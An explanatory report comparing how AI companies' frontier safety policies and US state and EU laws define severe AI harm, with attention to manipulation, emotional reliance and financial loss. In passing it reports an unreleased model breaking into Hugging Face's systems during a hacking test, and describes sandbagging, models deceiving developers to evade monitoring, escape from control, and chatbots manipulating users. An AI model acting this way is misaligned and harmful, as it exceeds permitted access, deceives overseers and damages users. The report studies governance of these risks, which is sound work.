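AI companies that put numbers on severe harm measure it in deaths and dollars. Cyberattacks are among the dangers they track most closely, so their policies don't focus only on bodily harm. The policies are much weaker on harm that builds up slowly among many users. OpenAI removed persuasion from its main policy in 2025, and Google covers manipulation only on an exploratory basis. Both companies say that other rules deal with lesser harms.

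### Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars

A frontier safety policy is a company's published rules for finding and limiting severe risks from its most capable AI models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An attack that emptied bank accounts across a continent could therefore qualify without injuring anyone. Lost privacy, lost rights and damage to public institutions count only if they cause death, grave injury or economic damage on that scale. The definition leaves open whether severe mental illness is a grave injury.

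The financial threshold is very high. A payroll failure that cost each worker $4,000 would have to hit 50 million workers to reach $200 billion. The threshold for bodily harm is also high, and a disaster that killed 500 people would not meet it. OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its wider safety work covers many lesser harms. The definition does not require the damage to come from one event, so in principle it could include the combined total of small losses to many people.

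OpenAI describes the model abilities that would make severe harm more likely, then tests for them. It tracks three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means using AI to speed up AI research. Each has two levels. A model at the "High" level significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must put adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level opens an unprecedented route to severe harm and needs safeguards even during development. A group of company leaders reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which decides.

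### Five tests for a risk

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria, which it based partly on an earlier framework from Meta:

- Plausible: someone can identify a chain of causes that leads from the AI to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can test for abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could reach the threshold in deaths, injuries or dollars.
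- Net new: people could not have caused the same harm with the tools of 2021, at least not on that scale or at that cost.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

Suppose a companion chatbot leads five million users to withdraw from the world and give up work for a year, each losing $50,000 in earnings. The total loss of $250 billion is severe enough. The risk is arguably net new, because the companion apps available in 2021 were much less convincing in conversation. It is much less likely to count as measurable. Testers can check before release whether the chatbot flatters people or discourages them from seeing friends, but they cannot easily tell how many users will leave their jobs as a result. The harm also builds up over months, and the company could change the chatbot once it noticed the problem.

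Suppose instead that an AI system wipes the records of several large banks in one night, causing the same total financial loss and again injuring no one. Customers feel the harm the next morning, and testers can build a copy of a bank's network to see whether the model can break into it. This second risk would probably pass all five tests.

Slow harm can still pass the last test if nobody can undo it. Publishing a country's genetic records, for example, would be irremediable, but it might not kill anyone or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. A lasting loss of trust in elections would also be hard to classify as severe, because there is no agreed way to express it in deaths or dollars.

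These criteria make sense because a company cannot tie safeguards to test results without a useful test, and it has more time to correct a slow harm than a fast one. But the extra time helps only if somebody notices the harm. Incident databases may not help much, since Mengesha and colleagues estimated that they record only a tiny share of chatbots' bad responses to suicidal users.

The same criteria can exclude bodily harm. If a chatbot's poor dietary advice caused 3,000 extra deaths from heart disease over ten years, the harm would be severe but neither immediate nor impossible to correct. OpenAI also stopped tracking nuclear and radiological weapons in 2025. It said that it could not fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that anyone trying to build such weapons faces large physical obstacles, such as obtaining fissile material. This decision suggests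 that the policy does not simply put physical dangers ahead of digital ones.

### The removal of persuasion

OpenAI used to rate persuasion alongside weapons and cyberattacks. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, dated December 2023 in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies (*OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*), had four levels for persuasion. It described the high and critical levels without mentioning a number of deaths. A model at the high level would be about as persuasive as a politician who could change opinion across a country, and a model at the critical level could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

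On paper, the persuasion category could block a release, because OpenAI could release a model only if its rating after safeguards was medium or lower. In 2024 it rated its o1 model medium for persuasion, based partly on a comparison of the model's arguments with ones people had posted on a Reddit debating forum. Testers judged o1 more persuasive than most of the human writers, but not much more persuasive than the best of them.

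In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, saying that it did not fit the new criteria and that many of the problems needed solutions across society. OpenAI did not specify which criterion persuasion failed. It pointed to its ban on using its products to manipulate political views, its investigations of influence operations, and its support for laws and technical standards that help people trace the origin of AI-generated content. It also promised to keep studying how its models persuade people and affect their emotional well-being.

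Critics immediately objected to the downgrade. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune that it looked like a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on technology and journalism, argued that OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion can be especially dangerous for children, people who know little about AI and people living under authoritarian governments. Her objection is difficult to answer with a single threshold for the whole population, because a chatbot that has little effect on most adults may still do great harm to a small group.

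OpenAI's case is stronger on measurement. The Reddit comparison measured how convincing arguments were, but some convincing arguments are harmless, and a government can do damage by repeating a weak one every day. The effect of a propaganda campaign also depends on who runs it, how many accounts they control and whether newspapers expose it. A model that scores well in a debate may add little to a campaign that already has skilled writers.

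The difficulty of measurement doesn't fully explain why OpenAI removed persuasion, because OpenAI created a second list, called "research categories", for dangers that are not ready for full tracking and need not meet the five criteria. That list includes nuclear weapons and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. OpenAI left persuasion off the list, although it could have kept it there while it looked for better tests. The omission is only moderate evidence that OpenAI underweights the harm from persuasion, because OpenAI kept some of the work going elsewhere and the research category for long-range autonomy includes a model's ability to trick people during a cyberattack.

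### Lower thresholds for legal compliance

OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026, mainly to meet legal duties in California and the EU. It covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, including risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. OpenAI still describes the older framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, so it now has two quite different thresholds for severe harm.

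Under the lower threshold, the payroll failure would have to affect just over 250,000 workers. One faulty update that stopped all their wages would probably count as one incident. If a chatbot persuaded the same number of people to hand over $4,000 each, a lawyer could argue that each conversation was a separate incident. A sudden failure would therefore reach the threshold much more easily than a scattered one. The threshold also covers deaths but not injuries, so several thousand severe psychotic episodes would reach it only through their costs or any deaths that followed.

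These numbers are only examples, so OpenAI can also include dangers that are harder to count. The policy covers four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over an AI system. Loss of control includes a model acting on its own in a way that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Extortion and theft can happen entirely through software, so this category clearly includes informational harm.

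OpenAI estimates severity and probability for three of the four risk areas and has three tiers for each. In the lowest cyber tier, for instance, a model offers about as much help as public sources or gives some technical help with known methods of attack. In the highest, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The fourth area, harmful manipulation, has no such estimates or tiers. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

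OpenAI recognises manipulation as a severe risk, but its policy doesn't describe what a mild, serious or extreme case would look like. OpenAI's preference for monitoring is a more convincing explanation for the missing tiers than the newness of the subject, since an influence operation involves real accounts and audiences that a laboratory test lacks. Newness didn't stop OpenAI from writing tiers for loss of control, most of which it calls exploratory. OpenAI could still grade the manipulation campaigns it discovers after release, perhaps by how many people they reached and whether they disrupted a vote.

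### The announced rewrite

In August 2026 OpenAI promised to change the older framework. During a test of hacking ability, one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company thought the framework no longer suited the systems it was building.

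OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) was more cautious, promising to "evolve" the framework to combine monitoring, alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) and security during training and after release. None of the announced changes concerned persuasion or the definition of severe harm. A new framework could therefore be much stricter about escaped models and still omit manipulation.

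OpenAI does not seem to have replaced the framework in the next few months. It released Astra under the existing framework in September, and its newsroom listed no new version among its safety posts from 7 October to 9 November. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes layers of protection from research to public release, including sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), alignment tests and monitoring. OpenAI had promised in August to address these subjects.

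### Google's exploratory level for manipulation

Google's main safety policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework*, still covers harmful manipulation. Version 3.1 (April 2026) also covers CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, and a combined category for AI research and misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend). For each of these four categories, it defines at least one "critical capability level", at which a model without safeguards could create a heightened risk of severe harm. It does not define "severe" by a number of deaths or a dollar amount.

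A model reaches Google's manipulation level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in ways that could reasonably lead to additional severe harm. Google warns that research on manipulation is at an early stage and that the company may change the level substantially.

Google introduced a lower tier in the same version, for risks of "significant but not severe" harm. The tier covers CBRN weapons and misalignment but not cyberattacks or manipulation, although Google may expand it as it studies the threats. A model that made moderately harmful cyberattacks or influence campaigns easier would therefore trigger no level in the framework.

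| Danger | Lower tier for significant harm? | Recommended security at the first critical level | Google's main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Yes | 2+ | Defences against some threats are difficult to build, but the likeliest users are not expert thieves |
| Cyberattack | No | 2+ | States may want the model, but automated defences and adaptation can help |
| Harmful manipulation | No | 2+ | Harm is slower, and society can defend itself |
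| AI research and misalignment | Yes, for models that can evade basic oversight | 3 | Thieves could use the model to build more powerful ones |

The security levels follow a scale from RAND, a research organisation. They describe how well a company should protect a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, because a thief who copies them may be able to remove its safeguards. Level 2+ adds protection against disloyal staff and well-funded criminal groups. Google recommends it for the first CBRN, cyber and manipulation capability levels alike. Once a model reaches any of these capability levels, Google must also prepare a safety case, a reasoned argument that it has reduced the risk enough, before releasing the model to the general public.

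On security, Google does not treat manipulation as less important than a chemical weapon, but it argues that the "lower velocity of harm" in manipulation counts against security measures that would greatly slow innovation. This is sensible for theft, because a government that learns of a stolen model may have time to warn the public. But the harm itself may be no smaller, since a campaign that takes three years to turn a country against vaccination could kill as many people as a rapid attack.

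Google's definition also requires misuse, so someone must use the model's ability to manipulate people for a harmful purpose. This fits a propaganda agency that uses a chatbot to deceive voters well, but it fits poorly when a chatbot draws a lonely user into a delusion without anyone intending it. Several of the lawsuits against OpenAI allege that kind of harm.

### An experiment with 10,101 people

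The AI laboratory Google DeepMind has tried to measure manipulation. In its 2026 study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India talked with an AI model about public policy, finance or health. The researchers measured changes in what the participants believed and did, and looked for manipulative tactics in the model's messages.

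The model used manipulative tactics when the researchers told it to, and it changed some participants' beliefs and behaviour. Using more of these tactics did not consistently make it more successful. Its effects differed between subjects and countries, so a reassuring result for health advice in Britain may not hold for financial advice in India.

That last result makes cheap testing difficult. A program can search thousands of transcripts for flattery, threats or false urgency, but the number it finds may be a poor guide to how many people change their minds, so researchers have to recruit human participants, which takes time and money. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a growing set of automated tests designed to keep up with more frequent releases. Tests of biological knowledge or hacking are much better suited to that approach than a study of thousands of people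 in three countries.

The experiment weakens the argument that manipulation is too vague to measure. But it measured changes in an experimental setting, where researchers cannot ethically ruin someone's finances or disrupt an election, and a changed answer is still far from a severe harm. That gap supports Google's decision to call its level exploratory. It also gives OpenAI some reason for caution, but not for leaving manipulation without any tiers.

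### Policies at other companies

Companies revise these policies often, so the table gives a date for each version. Anthropic, for example, has rewritten its policy since the versions shown here.

| Policy | Numbers for severe or catastrophic harm | Main dangers covered | Treatment of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, AI self-improvement | Left to other policies |
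| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion from one incident | CBRN weapons, cyberattack, manipulation, loss of control | Listed, without tiers |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework (2026) | None | CBRN weapons, cyberattack, manipulation, AI research and misalignment | One exploratory level |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (2023 definition, 2024 categories) | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, as examples | CBRN weapons, AI research | Acknowledged, but not yet understood well enough for commitments |
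| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (2025) | None | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattack | No separate category, but large-scale scams count under cyberattack |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework (2025) | None | CBRN weapons, cyberattack, advanced autonomy | Not a tracked capability |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (2025) | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion | Weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control | No separate category, but tests for dishonesty |

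Meta's policy contains the clearest example of an informational harm that counts as catastrophic. One of its cybersecurity outcomes is widespread economic damage to individuals or companies from long-running scams, such as romance scams. An AI system that ran these scams by itself could take a few thousand dollars from each of a million people. Meta counts the total damage as catastrophic, even though no single loss would be. These scams are also a form of manipulation, which suggests that companies find manipulation easier to include in their policies when they can count the stolen money.

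These four other companies all focused on weapons, attacks and uncontrolled or self-accelerating AI. The similarity is only weak evidence that each reached the same judgement about severity independently, because OpenAI acknowledges borrowing from Meta's criteria and Anthropic's reporting methods, and several companies drew on the same early proposals.

### Astra's cyber rating

OpenAI's treatment of Astra is the best evidence that these policies take disembodied software seriously. OpenAI has tracked cyberattack as a category from the start. A model is Critical in that category if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

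On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at this level. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws nobody had known about. In a test led by experts, Astra built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a web page.

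Although none of these tests involved an injury, OpenAI imposed safeguards that delayed training and used extra computing power. It had paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It encrypted stored copies of Astra and monitored every use of the model with tools inside the company. OpenAI estimated that monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as the work it was checking. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round the model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for its predecessor.

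A model rated Critical can still be released, as Astra was. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on 3 September. OpenAI judged that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough, and it limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities.

The risk of physical harm probably strengthens OpenAI's case for tracking cyberattacks, without being a condition for it. The company's framework mentions attacks on military and industrial systems, and a hacker who shuts down a hospital may kill patients. But the framework's definition of severe harm would also cover a purely financial attack, and it describes the High level in terms of the number of attacks and the balance between attackers and defenders.

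### Fast and countable, or physical?

The policies fit a division between fast, testable dangers and slow, diffuse ones better than a division between physical and digital ones. The table compares the two explanations, using the main ways in which each harm would probably happen:

| Danger | Mainly physical? | Fast and testable? | OpenAI's older framework | Google's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
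| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Tracked | Critical level and lower tier |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Fast, but hard to test | Research category | Part of the CBRN category |
| Cyberattack | No | Yes | Tracked | Critical level |
| AI self-improvement | No | Testable, with indirect harm | Tracked | Two critical levels, with the strongest security |
| Manipulation | No | Often neither | Left to other policies | Exploratory critical level |

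OpenAI and Google treat some capabilities as severe risks even when they injure no one directly. OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement but not nuclear weapons. Google recommends its strongest security for a model that can fully automate AI research, although that work does not physically touch anyone.

Self-improvement also fits the second explanation imperfectly. Faster research doesn't kill anyone by itself, and the path from it to thousands of deaths is longer and more speculative than the path from a wave of false medical advice. OpenAI tracks self-improvement because capabilities might grow faster than anyone could oversee them, perhaps irreversibly. OpenAI can also test whether a model does the work of a research engineer. A company that tracks self-improvement despite its indirect route to harm cannot exclude persuasion merely because that route is indirect too. It has to justify the exclusion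 by how well the risk can be measured, whether the harm can be corrected, or how large the harm is likely to be.

The AI experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed thought false information was less likely than weapons and cyberattacks to cause a catastrophe, so a company whose policy deals only with catastrophes could reasonably put weapons first. But the experts did not think the chance negligible, and their answers do not support leaving false information out of a policy on severe harm.

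Criteria that favor fast and testable dangers can unintentionally exclude informational harm. Bombs and poisons usually injure people quickly, while distress, dependence and distrust tend to grow over months. Some bodily harms are slow and some informational harms are sudden, but the criteria probably exclude a larger share of informational harm than of bodily harm. Whether that matters depends on how well the companies handle the excluded harms elsewhere.

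### Tests for emotional reliance

OpenAI's other policies can cover harms such as emotional reliance. In October 2025, the company changed how ChatGPT responds to users in distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* covered psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI. OpenAI already had standard tests for suicide and self-harm, and it added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to the tests it runs on future models.

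The number of people who may be affected explains the concern about emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer reported that OpenAI estimated about 0.15% of users showed possible signs of heightened attachment in a given week. That would be about a million of the 700 million weekly users OpenAI had reported in August 2025. Many of them may have been well, because a sign of attachment is not an injury, and Platformer noted that there was no agreement on what healthy use looks like.

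In the test, a model responds to difficult conversations and a second language model grades the responses. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says the grader checks whether a response breaks the company's rules on unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment. According to The Decoder, the share of acceptable responses rose with the October update from 50% to 97% for emotional dependence, and from 27% to 92% for psychosis and related conditions.

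This is a large improvement, and OpenAI kept the tests, including them in its safety review before releasing GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did better than its predecessor on emotional reliance among users under 18. OpenAI trains the model not to take part in romantic role-play with these users or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. For users of any age, the model should not encourage exclusive or dependent relationships.

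The companies are therefore right that a harm missing from a catastrophe policy can still get attention. For emotional reliance, ordinary safety tests may even work better than such a policy, because they can detect a problem that affects one user in a thousand, while a threshold of thousands of deaths would exclude it.

But the two systems serve different purposes. The emotional reliance test measures whether an answer follows OpenAI's rules, not whether users become lonelier, stop working or fall ill. A model could pass on every message and still harm users over hundreds of acceptable conversations. The score is also a poor estimate of how often things go wrong, because OpenAI builds such tests from difficult cases that earlier models answered poorly.

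The systems also differ in what follows from a bad result. Under the Preparedness Framework, a High or Critical rating commits OpenAI to specific kinds of safeguards before release, and the safety committee of OpenAI's board oversees the decision. OpenAI describes emotional reliance as one of the baseline safety metrics it uses to review each model and compare it with the previous one. The framework sets no level of emotional reliance at which OpenAI must stop training or delay a release, as it did with Astra's hacking abilities.

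## Which harms count as severe in AI law?

California, New York and Illinois define a catastrophic AI risk in the same way, mainly by the number of casualties and the amount of financial damage. A purely financial loss can count only if it exceeds $1 billion, whereas one bodily injury can be enough to make an incident reportable. The EU's AI Act sets no such thresholds and treats breaches of fundamental rights as serious incidents, but its rules for systems that decide on jobs, loans and benefits do not apply until December 2027.

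### One definition in three states

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. It covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property". The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

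- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Property can be "tangible or intangible", so a model that emptied the accounts of a large bank's customers could meet the definition without injuring anyone. Distress, lost privacy and lost rights count only if they lead to casualties or property losses on the same scale. A fall in share value never counts, so if a model hacked a news agency and published a false story that cut a company's market value by $5 billion, the shareholders' losses would not count toward the threshold.

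New York started with a different definition. An early New York State Senate print of the RAISE Act defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of damage to "rights in money or property". It did not require the harm to come from a single incident. It also covered any conduct by a largely autonomous model that would be a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) still lists a threshold of 100 deaths for New York and 50 for California in its comparison of the two states' laws.

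Legislators replaced that definition with California's in 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The new wording appears in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The law is now stricter about bodily harm, since a disaster that kills 60 people can qualify, but more lenient about scattered financial harm, because a developer can argue that such harm did not come from a single incident.

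Illinois followed in July 2026, when supporters of SB 315 held a signing event that Capitol News Illinois covered. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's definition almost word for word. The main differences between the three laws lie elsewhere:

| Law | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum civil penalty | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
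| California, SB 53 | 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Safety frameworks and annual audits from 1 January 2028 |

The definition implies that each casualty is equivalent to about $20 million, since it equates 50 casualties with $1 billion, whether the people die or survive serious injuries. California's bill had also once set the number at more than 100 deaths, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Both states roughly halved the number of casualties but kept the dollar figure, which roughly doubled the dollar equivalent of each casualty. There is no sign that legislators intended to price a life. They may simply have chosen round numbers that seemed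 large enough to be catastrophic.

### One injury or a billion dollars

Companies do not have to wait for 50 deaths before they report. The state laws also define a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four events:

| Event | Harm needed before a company must report it |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them | A death or bodily injury |
| A developer loses control of a model | A death or bodily injury |
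| A catastrophic risk materialises | Most naturally, more than 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | None, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |

The priority the laws give to bodily harm is clearest in their reporting rules. If a model escapes its developer's control and someone breaks a wrist as a result, the developer must report it. If the same model wipes a hospital group's records, causing $900 million in losses but no injuries, the developer may not have to report it. A lawyer could argue that smaller losses also count once a catastrophic risk has begun to materialise, but that reading is less natural.

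California's legislators deliberately narrowed the list of reportable incidents. According to the California State Assembly's summary, one amendment limited certain kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". That explains why the theft of a model's weights is not reportable by itself, but not why the harm has to be bodily.

SB 53's whistleblower provisions define "critical safety incident" more broadly than its reporting rules do. They include the theft of a model's weights if it causes death, bodily injury, or any damage to or loss of property, however small. The difference has little practical effect, because the broader definition only helps to determine which employees the law protects. But the legislature could have included smaller financial losses in the reporting rules by adding the same few words.

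Bodily harm also gets priority in the rules on reporting and whistleblowers. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. No financial loss, however large, triggers that deadline. SB 53 also protects employees who disclose a substantial danger "to the public health or safety" resulting from a catastrophic risk. An employee who warned of a billion-dollar theft would probably need another ground for protection, such as a breach of the law's transparency rules or California's general protection for whistleblowers.

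### Breaches of fundamental rights in the EU

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of four outcomes. The European Commission (2025) lists them in its draft guidance:

- someone's death, or serious harm to their health
- disruption to critical infrastructure that is serious and cannot be reversed
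- a breach of duties under EU law "intended to protect fundamental rights"
- serious harm to property or the environment.

None of these has a minimum number of victims or dollars. *AI Act incident notification*, a legal commentary, argues that the word "any" means there is no hierarchy of severity among the four. On that reading, a discriminatory recruitment program and a fatal medical device are both serious incidents and bad enough to report, even if EU lawmakers thought one was worse than the other. The definition requires harm to health, property and the environment to be "serious", but does not apply that word to breaches of rights.

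The Act's list of banned practices gives even more weight to non-physical harm. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk and lists nine practices at the highest level, "unacceptable". They include harmful manipulation, social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and, from December 2026, systems that generate non-consensual intimate images. A company can do most of these things without physically endangering anyone. The list is good evidence that informational harm can reach the top of a legal scale, but it classifies uses of AI rather than amounts of harm, so it cannot be used to determine how many victims of manipulation are as bad as one death.

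### Guidance that remains a draft

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. In September 2025 the European Commission published draft guidance on this duty. It invited comments until 7 November, according to *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*.

The draft guidance is narrower than the Act. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that a breach of rights would be reportable only if it significantly interfered with rights in the EU's Charter on a large scale. Examples include discriminatory recruitment and credit scoring. Without such a limit, a provider might have to report every loan application that its software wrongly rejected. But with the limit, serious harm to one person's health remains reportable while a grave breach of one person's rights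 may not be, a distinction absent from Article 3(49).

However, a harm that injures no one can have a shorter reporting deadline than a death. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* lists deadlines of 15 days in general, 10 days if the incident may have caused a death, and two days for a widespread infringement. Freshfields describes a widespread infringement as a cross-border breach of EU law that harms, or is likely to harm, people's collective interests. Such a breach need not injure anyone. Its deadline is probably shorter because a breach that affects several countries may still be spreading.

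Latham & Watkins also note that some sectors, such as critical infrastructure, already have equivalent reporting rules. Providers in those sectors would use Article 73 only to report breaches of fundamental rights, and would report everything else under the sector's own rules. The AI Act therefore fills a gap in those sectors' rules for reporting non-physical harm.

The guidance still seems to be unfinished. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, lists it as a draft on a page that already takes account of the 2026 changes to the Act. The EU made those changes in the Digital Omnibus on AI, published on 24 July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. The Omnibus postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment and credit-scoring programs, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. It did not clearly postpone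 Article 73, but the duty in that article covers only high-risk systems, so it can have little effect until the rules that classify a system as high-risk apply.

### Four risks from general-purpose models

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, have a separate duty. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, Article 55 requires them to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover this duty.

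The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the Act, names four systemic risks that they must always assess: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers the same four. The first three closely match the conduct that California, New York and Illinois list, but harmful manipulation does not. The Code describes it as the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. A model that helped a government mislead millions of voters could therefore pose a systemic risk in the EU, but it would pose a catastrophic risk in California only if it also did something on the state's list and caused enough casualties or losses.

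The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 shows how the two approaches differ. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, write that the break-in was reportable under the AI Act, though future incidents may not be. They also write that OpenAI told the AI Office about it. Under SB 53, a break-in that injured nobody and cost less than $1 billion would probably be reportable only if the models had also deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke deception.

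Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response.

### 50,000 refused claims

Suppose a welfare agency uses a program built on a frontier model to decide who receives benefits. For six months, the program wrongly refuses 50,000 people payments of $800 a month, and refuses people with foreign surnames far more often than others. The claimants lose $240 million in total. Some fall behind on their rent, but nobody is physically hurt.

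None of the three states would require the model's developer to report the wrongly refused claims. The total loss is well under $1 billion, and would pass that figure only if each claimant lost more than $20,000. Even then, the event would not qualify, because the program did nothing on the list. It helped nobody build a weapon, and it stayed under the agency's control. Wrongly refusing a claim is not theft, since the program took nothing and the agency kept the money by mistake.

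The result would be the same if 60 of the claimants died because they could no longer afford their medicine. The deaths would exceed the threshold, but the program's conduct would still not be on the list. The definition of catastrophic risk therefore excludes much bodily harm as well as informational harm. The definition is better evidence that legislators were worried about weapons, attacks and runaway models than that they thought lost benefits unimportant.

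In the EU, the program's provider would probably have to report the refusals within 15 days, but only once the postponed rules apply. The Commission names access to essential public services as a high-risk use of AI, and it lists applications for public benefits among the decisions in which people may suffer an unfair disadvantage. Discrimination by surname is likely to breach EU equality law, and 50,000 refusals are surely large-scale. The case would be less clear if the program had added up incomes wrongly for everyone, because the provider would need to identify a duty protecting fundamental rights that the error had breached.

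Small changes to the facts alter the answers. The EU column assumes that the rules for high-risk systems already apply and that the Commission keeps its draft guidance:

| Event | Reportable in the three states? | Reportable in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| The program wrongly refuses 50,000 people and discriminates by surname | No | Probably, as a breach of rights |
| It does the same to 50 people | No | Probably not, because the scale is small |
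| One refused claimant cannot buy medicine and dies | Probably not, because nobody lost control of the model | Yes, if the refusal led to the death |
| The model escapes control and steals $1.2 billion in benefits | Yes | Probably, as serious harm to property |
| The model escapes control and one person suffers a minor injury | Yes | Not on that ground alone |

### How narrow should the thresholds be?

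Supporters of narrow thresholds can point to industry criticism, reported by DLA Piper (2025), that many terms in the EU's definition are vague or undefined, which makes it hard to set up a reporting system. A company can usually establish quickly whether someone died, but its lawyers can argue for weeks over whether an error breached a duty that protects fundamental rights.

Narrow thresholds also limit false alarms. If developers had to report every harmful answer from a model with hundreds of millions of users, officials might miss the reports that mattered. Developers also may not know that a harm has occurred. A company that supplies a model to a welfare agency does not normally see the agency's decisions, so the agency is better placed to notice that it has refused too many people.

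SB 53 describes its duties as "cumulative" with those under other laws, so those laws still apply. The New York and Illinois texts contain the same principle. A claimant whom the program wrongly refused can still appeal and may be able to sue for discrimination. The legislature described SB 53 as a response to catastrophic risks such as hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, so it is unsurprising that the law does not mention benefits.

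These arguments justify limiting the kinds of conduct the laws cover better than they justify the gap between the thresholds of one injury and $1 billion. A duty to report any escaped model that caused more than $10 million in losses would be just as clear as the present rule. It would also produce few false alarms, because it would apply only after a developer had lost control of a model. Some minimum makes sense, since an escaped model might only run up a small computing bill, but it does not have to be $1 billion.

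Other laws are also a weaker safeguard when harm is spread among many people. Each refused claimant sees only her own letter and may assume she made a mistake on the form. An appeal can restore her payments without revealing the other 49,999 refusals, while an incident report would show the pattern. She also could not recover the missing money under the EU product liability rules, because they exclude purely financial loss.

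From 2 December 2027, the EU plans to address part of this problem by requiring certain organisations to assess how a high-risk system would affect fundamental rights before they use it, and to notify the authorities of the results. This puts some of the responsibility on the agency, which can see the refusals, as well as on the company that built the program. Uuk reports that the Commission is collecting comments on a template for these assessments until 15 January 2027.

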